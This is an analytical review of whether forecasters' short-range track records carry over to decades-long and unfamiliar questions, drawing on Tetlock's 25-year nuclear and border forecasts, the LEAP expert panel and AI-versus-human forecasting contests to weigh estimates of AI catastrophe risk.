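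## How far does forecasting skill carry over to longer horizons and new subjects?

Many experts and forecasters have a record on real questions about elections, wars or next year's economy. That record would help with AI risk if it reflected skill instead of luck, and if the skill carried over to a different subject and a much longer wait. Research from outside AI gives strong evidence that forecasting skill lasts for months. The evidence about decades and new subjects is much thinner and varies greatly by subject.

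### Skill, luck and the length of a record

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used two seasons of a later IARPA tournament to test how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast on 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. The researchers put the questions in the order they resolved and compared each person's accuracy on the first half with their accuracy on the second. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they adjusted for hard questions and for the date of each forecast. In 2019, with 547 paid participants and 398 questions, it was between 0.54 and 0.66. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the first half was no guide to the second, and 1 would mean that it was a perfect guide.)

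Longer records probably explain part of the difference between the seasons. The average participant answered only 14 questions in 2018 but 55 in 2019, and a score based on more questions contains less luck. Psychologists call the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people the reliability of a test. They have a standard formula for how it grows with the number of questions, n:

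reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between people's accuracy on any two single questions. The 2019 halves contained about 27 questions per person and correlated at 0.54 or more, which implies an r of about 0.04. With that r, 23 questions give a reliability of 0.5 and 100 give about 0.8. These figures are rough because some participants answered far more questions than others.

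Robert de Neufville, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future, that as a rule of thumb it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. He says the project's participants took nine months to build such a record. A hypothetical example shows why so many questions are needed. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and Ana always forecasts 70% while Ben always forecasts 60%. Ana will have the better Brier score only 65% of the time after ten questions, and 84% of the time after 100.

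Once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the best predictor of later accuracy, ahead of the reasoning and knowledge tests that participants had taken at the start. But weighting the forecasts by estimated skill brought only modest gains. Himmelstein and colleagues found that their best weights lowered the Brier score on new questions by about 13% in the first season and 5% in the second, compared with equal weighting. Those questions came from the same tournament and resolved within months, which made them a very favourable test of weighting. The researchers say it is an open question how well the results apply to other subjects.

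### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser's review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found that people often worded them too loosely to judge and rarely attached probabilities. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the review, points out that a government agency may stop measuring something before a forecast about it comes due.

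Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, collected a rare set of forecasts that avoid these problems. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the full set scored.

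Tetlock's team chose these subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance of being right. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and the team left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. In other ways the conditions were poor. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. In 1997, participants counted as specialists if they said they had written about the subject. By that definition, 11 of the 34 participants were specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 were specialists on borders.

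The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
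| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their average lead was 0.40 times its typical variation from case to case. They gave countries that did go nuclear within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-specialists, and they raised fewer false alarms. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where everyone's error grew with the horizon 2.5 times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons.

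Part of that growth occurs because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. A fairer measure of skill is how much of the base-rate error the forecasters removed. On nuclear weapons, the specialists removed about two-thirds of it at ten years and still removed half at 25. On borders, both groups removed about a third at ten years and only about a tenth at 25.

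The evidence for the specialists' lead is weaker than it looks, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the lead was a fluke by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the lead would have been 0.43 instead of 0.40, and if Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had built one too, it would have been 0.36. The lead would therefore have survived those outcomes, but the researchers still describe the study as small and exploratory.

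The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to a forecast of catastrophe. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years, and the others put it at 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

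The specialists put the risk over the next 100 years at 40%, and the others put it at 42%. Giving the specialists more weight would have lowered the short-term estimate but barely changed the 100-year one. The same isn't true of AI, where superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about 2100.

Long-range questions also require working out how risk builds up over time, a skill that short-range questions barely test. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Someone with an excellent record on questions about next year could still make this mistake about 2100.

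### Generalists and specialists

Generalists with good forecasting records have beaten specialists on short-range questions about world politics. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) compares the Good Judgment Project's scores on more than 400 questions with those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information. The project's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower. Its training and teamwork also contributed to this lead, so the margin over the analysts doesn't measure how much better one superforecaster is than one analyst.

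Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of one to five years also found that experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to do better than people from other fields. The 25-year results on borders fit that pattern, but those on nuclear weapons don't. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecasts suggest that many specialists, unlike the outsiders, thought along these lines.

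One possible explanation is that specialists know how to look for the reactors, enriched material and years of work that a bomb requires. Borders often move because of a war or the collapse of a government, and knowing a region's history may not help much with predicting when. AI risk involves both kinds of change. Chip supply and computing power change slowly and can be measured, but what companies and governments do with powerful systems may be as hard to foresee as a war.

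The generalists in the 25-year study weren't superforecasters, so it doesn't show how superforecasters would compare with specialists over decades. The Good Judgment Project's results don't show this either, because its questions avoided very unlikely events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They don't know how rare an event has to be before the benefits disappear, and they wrote that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks.

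### A simple model of transfer

A short formula shows how much a good record should count when the question changes. Measure everything in standard deviations from the average forecaster, with higher numbers for better forecasters, and assume that skill and luck follow bell curves. Call the observed short-term score z and its reliability R. Because some of the score is luck, the best estimate of a person's true short-term skill is √R × z. If the correlation between true short-term skill and true long-term skill is ρ, then the best estimate of their long-term skill is ρ times that:

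expected long-term skill = ρ × √R × z

Suppose Ana's score is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of forecasters. If the reliability is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.3, Ana's expected advantage on long-term questions is 0.3 × √0.5 × 2, or about 0.4 standard deviations, which is better than about 66% of forecasters. Ana also has about a one-in-three chance of being worse than average on long-term questions.

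The next table shows how Ana's expected advantage changes with a longer record or a different correlation. The numbers of questions come from the rough calculation for the 2019 tournament.

| Correlation ρ | R = 0.5 (about 23 questions) | R = 0.8 (about 100) | R = 1 (unlimited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

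Asking more questions raises Ana's expected advantage, but with a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number can't raise it above 0.6. Doubling the correlation would raise it more than any number of extra questions could.

The correlation is the only unknown part of the formula. Estimating it requires scores for the same people at both horizons, preferably for many people. Tetlock's study compares groups, so it doesn't supply the figure. If a study of 34 forecasters, the size of the 1997 group, found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.58, so a good record could be anything from worthless to very useful.

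For AI catastrophe, the correlation would have to hold across a longer wait, a different subject and a much rarer event all at once. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true value could even be negative. In the nuclear-war forecasts, for example, people who dismiss the danger score better as long as no catastrophe occurs, and the same dismissiveness that improves their scores may make some of them wrong about the danger.

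### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can quickly build a far longer forecasting record than any human. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasters, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Other AI models forecast the answers, and agents later looked up what had happened. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found four errors. The test separated the models well, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

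Luck has little effect on a score from 1,499 questions. If AI systems resemble the human forecasters of 2019, such a record has a reliability of more than 0.98. Using that reliability in the formula moves an AI system with Ana's score from the first column of the table to the last, but does not change the correlation.

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about level with the best humans on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the humans won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. One point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. The humans had won by about 20 points in the second quarter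 of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for AI systems now answering different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because its humans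 and machines answered the same new questions.

Another objection is that forecasters can do well on half of ForecastBench by copying the market price. The questions in that half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price they were given. Parity on these questions may therefore partly show that both sides know when not to change a good estimate.

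People who follow AI forecasting closely have changed their minds about how good it is. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now thinks that AI systems are nearly as good as the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. (He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems.) Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that they equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the open problem is how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question.

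AI forecasting skill already seems to vary with the type of question. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the AI team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions about quantities but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures don't mean much. In July, Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that machines were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else.

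So far, people can check long-range forecasts only by seeing whether the forecasters agree. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. They gave estimates of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement shows that the systems can imitate good human reasoning, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way. When he asked the systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, they gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty and decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable. He admitted that this looked bad, and there was no long-range record he could have used to check whether he was right.

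Testing AI systems on old questions won't produce that record. A current model can't make a true forecast from 1997, because its training data includes what happened next. Researchers could train a model only on older texts, but it would be a different forecaster from the one whose advice they want. AI systems do make it easier to measure how well skill carries over across shorter gaps. An organiser could score hundreds of systems on the same subjects at one month and at one year, then check how far the rankings hold between the two horizons and across subjects. That would give the first good estimates of how quickly the correlation falls, although applying them to forecasts for 2100 would still require a large extrapolation.

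## What have the AI forecasts that have come due shown?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly to find out whether the most accurate forecasters would be worried or sceptical. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the first 38 questions to resolve, and accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried a forecaster was. AI has since overtaken many forecasts made in 2025 as well, including some for 2030 and one for 2040. These results provide a small record of who underestimated AI's abilities, but it isn't obvious that those people's views on catastrophe should be given less weight.

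### Thirty-eight scored questions

The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference could easily have been luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

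Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, more than five times the gap between groups. But individuals did not beat two formulas that involve no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these formulas are hard to beat on such questions. The medians may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but they did no better than extending the trend.

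AI was an exception because it progressed much faster than most participants expected. They made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
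|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI's progress, but the experts did so by less. The four outcomes are far from independent, since the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they count as one piece of evidence, an observer who started with even odds between the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts' by about 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

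Experts' AI forecasts were closer to the truth than superforecasters', but this may not mean that the experts understood AI better. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were further off than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect more of it.

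### What a correlation near zero can bear

In its main test, the institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in the groups' median risk estimates. It concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

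Part of the problem is noise in the accuracy scores. Using the reliability formula and the rough figure of 0.04 from the 2019 tournament, 38 questions give a reliability of about 0.6, and four questions give only 0.14. Noise reduces the observed correlation to the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.5 with people's estimates of AI risk, which would be a strong link, the observed correlation would be about 0.39 using all 38 questions and only 0.19 using the four AI questions. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction.

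So the result is decent evidence against a strong link between general forecasting skill and belonging to either camp, but much weaker evidence about skill at forecasting AI. The easy questions weaken the evidence further, because questions that nearly everyone correctly answers with "almost certainly not" do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a simple model to show that even 100 questions don't reliably reveal the best forecasters. To take an extreme case, suppose every event is a coin toss. Ana knows this and always says 50%, while 50 other people say 30% or 70% at random. Any one guesser beats Ana's Brier score over 100 questions only if more than 60 of their guesses fall on the right side, and the chance of that is about 2%. With 50 guessers, the chance that at least one beats her is about 59%, and with only 38 questions it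 is over 99%.

Sorting people into quarters is safer than picking a winner. Over 38 questions, Ana would still beat about 87% of the guessers and would usually finish in the top quarter. But real forecasters are much closer to each other in skill than Ana is to a random guesser, so many of the tournament's participants probably landed in the wrong quarter.

The scores also average across several subjects, so someone who foresaw the progress of language models but was badly wrong about hydrogen gets a middling score, as does someone with the opposite pattern. If skill is as specific to a subject as the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders suggest, this averaging would hide the people whose AI forecasts deserve more attention. Scoring AI separately would fix that but leave very few questions to score.

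Questions that both camps answer the same way can't be used to distinguish between them, and neither can seed questions about current systems. In 2022, for example, both camps thought a catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely. Even the AI experts, who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, placed almost all of that risk after 2030.

Forecasters' track records could still be useful for weighting their opinions, despite the near-zero correlation. The institute correlated accuracy with opinion, but the case for weighting depends on whether people who are accurate now are also more accurate about 2100. Suppose the four least accurate of eight forecasters put the risk at 1%, 1%, 19% and 19%, and the four most accurate put it at 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%. Both groups average 10%, so accuracy has no correlation with the estimates. But if 10% is the right answer, the more accurate forecasters are all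 much closer to it, and their records would help identify the better estimates.

In the tournament, accuracy didn't distinguish the two camps. Both had accurate forecasters, so weighting by these scores would leave the combined estimate of AI risk roughly unchanged. It would also be useful to check whether the more accurate participants agreed more closely with one another, which a correlation can't show.

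### How enthusiasts did in 2025

Later forecasts are a better test of how well people predict AI in particular. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. The respondents were fairly junior and expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

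Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how often it did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
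| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, the ranges contained the answer about 77% of the time, close to 80%. The big miss was revenue, which many respondents expected to double or triple, as it had in earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that it grew almost fivefold. Even people who were unusually excited about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

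The survey's respondents did less well on the questions most directly about danger. OpenAI rates its models' risk in several areas, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are very few, and OpenAI decided the outcomes by rating its own products. But many respondents made a substantive mistake about risk when they predicted that AI wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help with these weapons.

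In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but they weren't more accurate. On the AI research tests, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this size between the groups would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

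Epoch AI explains that this could happen because some people expect scores on AI tests to rise quickly but still expect a long wait for human-level AI, since they think the tests measure it poorly. Its examples are Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A test score that both of them expect can't show which of them is right. The survey also can't do much to show whether worried or unworried people are right, because it included so few unworried people.

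### What the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected

A more eminent group has been forecasting AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff from AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give a median and a range for most quantities and explain their reasons in writing. The first three surveys took experts a median of 44 minutes each.

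About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Different kinds of experts gave similar answers, so a government that wants better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't gain much by preferring computer scientists to economists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected somewhat less progress.

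The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* survey (2025) was taken by 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave the event a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

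It happened within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

Scored as a yes-or-no question, the 60% forecast did fairly well, with a Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect its large error about timing. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years works out to about 6% a year, so someone with that view should have been very surprised to see the problem solved in the first year. By the same calculation, an expert at 81% should have given the first year about 10%, and an expert at 30% about 2%. The early success therefore favours the 81% forecast over the 30% forecast by between 4 and 5 to 1, though it should have surprised the expert at 81% as well.

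The panel also gave probabilities for 2027 and 2030, which will better show which forecasters are more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said this question hadn't felt harder than others, but that people's accuracy would show whether it was.

Other AI researchers had been even further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI progress and sits on LEAP, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

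Most LEAP experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% expected 90% or more. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most of the panel's. The AI Digest's junior volunteers correctly expected 40% by the end of 2025, so the panel's experience and citations evidently didn't help it much on this question.

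Late in 2025 the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the forecast for 2026 was far too low. The leap was smaller than it looked, though. According to a note on the result, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

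METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a time horizon. This is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours by December, and in October still thought that was on track.

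By then the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts by 2030. Assuming that a majority of panellists will accept this century that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters expected this to happen by 2047 and the experts by 2050.

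The superforecasters had changed their minds more than the experts had. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 means the most important of a century. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

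Todd scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts underestimated progress by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described, although it too underestimated revenue.

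Todd's assessment is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to compare, and some were only loose statements about trends. Nearly all the errors also have the same cause, which is that AI progress sped up after 2024 and many forecasters, including Todd, weren't sure the faster pace would last. If progress had slowed instead, the ranking might have been reversed. Forecasts of slow progress were also right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

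LEAP could eventually provide a much better ranking, because it scores the same people on many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. But no individual accuracy scores seem to have appeared by the tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Most of that survey, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, concerned outcomes in 2030 or later. One exception was the panel's estimate that AI chatbot users would need to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026.

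### From capability forecasts to risk forecasts

A fairly direct argument for counting these errors against a forecaster's view of catastrophe is that systems that can do more can also do more damage. LEAP's experts agree. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

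For simplicity, this example ignores the moderate scenario. If Ben accepts those two figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, his overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the past year leads him to raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, his estimate more than doubles to 8.4%, even though his view of how dangerous powerful AI would be hasn't changed.

On these figures, a mistake about capabilities can change the estimate at most fivefold, from 2% to 10%. But *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, reports estimates of 0.12% from the sceptics and 20% from the worried group, more than 160 times as high. Most of a gap that large has to come from disagreement about other questions, such as how hard powerful AI will be to control or how well governments will respond.

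Another argument is that a superforecaster who gives an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance may be relying on the rule that dramatic things seldom happen soon. The rule works for most questions, as the success of the no-change formula in the tournament shows, but it failed repeatedly on AI. It may also be lowering the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. Anyone persuaded by this should look at a forecaster's reasons before giving that forecaster less weight, because another person could reach the same low estimate by thinking carefully about safeguards.

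The superforecasters' revisions weaken this argument but don't refute it. They updated faster than the experts when the evidence changed, so they aren't simply unwilling to change their minds. Giving them less weight in December 2026 because of what they thought in October 2022 would penalize them for an error that many of them have since corrected. But their revised forecast for METR's time horizon was nearly out of date by the end of the survey that collected it, so the correction may have been too small.

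Weighting experts by their success at forecasting capabilities would also, by Todd's account, give a lot of influence to the heads of AI companies, who had the most information about their own unreleased models and a financial interest in predicting rapid progress. It may be sensible to listen to them about next year's models, but few people would want their confidence that their own products are safe to count for more because they forecast capabilities well.

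Cleo Nardo makes a stronger objection in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). Nardo argues that people with good records on AI earned them mainly by extending trends in technical progress, but that politics, economics and culture increasingly determine how AI will turn out. For example, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But it wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would noticeably shift people's political views. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, also did well on technology but wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI efforts by mid-2026. China's leading labs are still competing.

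These two scenarios come from overlapping groups of writers, and listing their hits and misses doesn't give an accuracy score. Still, the pattern fits the 2025 survey, where forecasters did well on most test scores and badly on revenue and public opinion. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires predicting how governments, companies and the public will behave over many decades, so a good record on capabilities covers only the easier part of the question.

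*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. It also proposes tracking which types of forecaster are most accurate, but notes that nobody yet knows how to extend such weights to distant questions. The results so far support using the weights for the next couple of years of AI progress. On these short-term questions, people who expected fast growth have been more accurate, though not yet by enough to be sure of their advantage.

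For forecasts of catastrophe, correcting the part that has gone wrong makes more sense than giving the expert less weight. A decision maker can ask each expert for two probabilities, one assuming slow progress and one assuming rapid progress, and combine them using the best available forecast of progress. Ben's estimate would rise to 8.4% even if he never changed his mind about the pace. His judgement of the danger from rapid progress would keep the same weight, since no forecast that has resolved so far bears on it.

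Forecasts of actual harm would test that judgement better than mathematics problems do, and LEAP has started to collect them. One question is whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters are more worried than experts here, with forecasts of 70% and 62%. Both groups give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly 17% by 2031 for superforecasters and 15% for experts, so their scores will be almost the same whether or not it happens by then.

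Questions about government action come due sooner but are harder to word. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so forecasters who expected that intervention get no credit for it, and those who thought governments would leave AI companies alone haven't yet been marked wrong.

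## Can forecasters be scored against one another's answers?

The 2022 tournament rewarded long-range forecasts with peer scoring, which uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. An organiser can ask two groups for the chance of an AI catastrophe and find out the next day how well each person predicted the other group's answers. The method also works for questions that never resolve, such as how many lives a law would have saved. But predicting other people's opinions is useful here only if those opinions are close to the truth.

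### Why agreement might stand in for the truth

The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the people behind it, as it was in the 2022 tournament. People who are close to the truth should therefore tend to be close to the median too. Let e be a forecaster's error and u the error of the group that serves as the reference. Averaged over many questions (E stands for the average), the squared distance between the two forecasts is

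E(e − u)² = E(e²) + E(u²) − 2E(eu)

The second term is the same for everyone. If the group has no consistent bias and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's, the last term is zero. Ranking people by their distance from the group then gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

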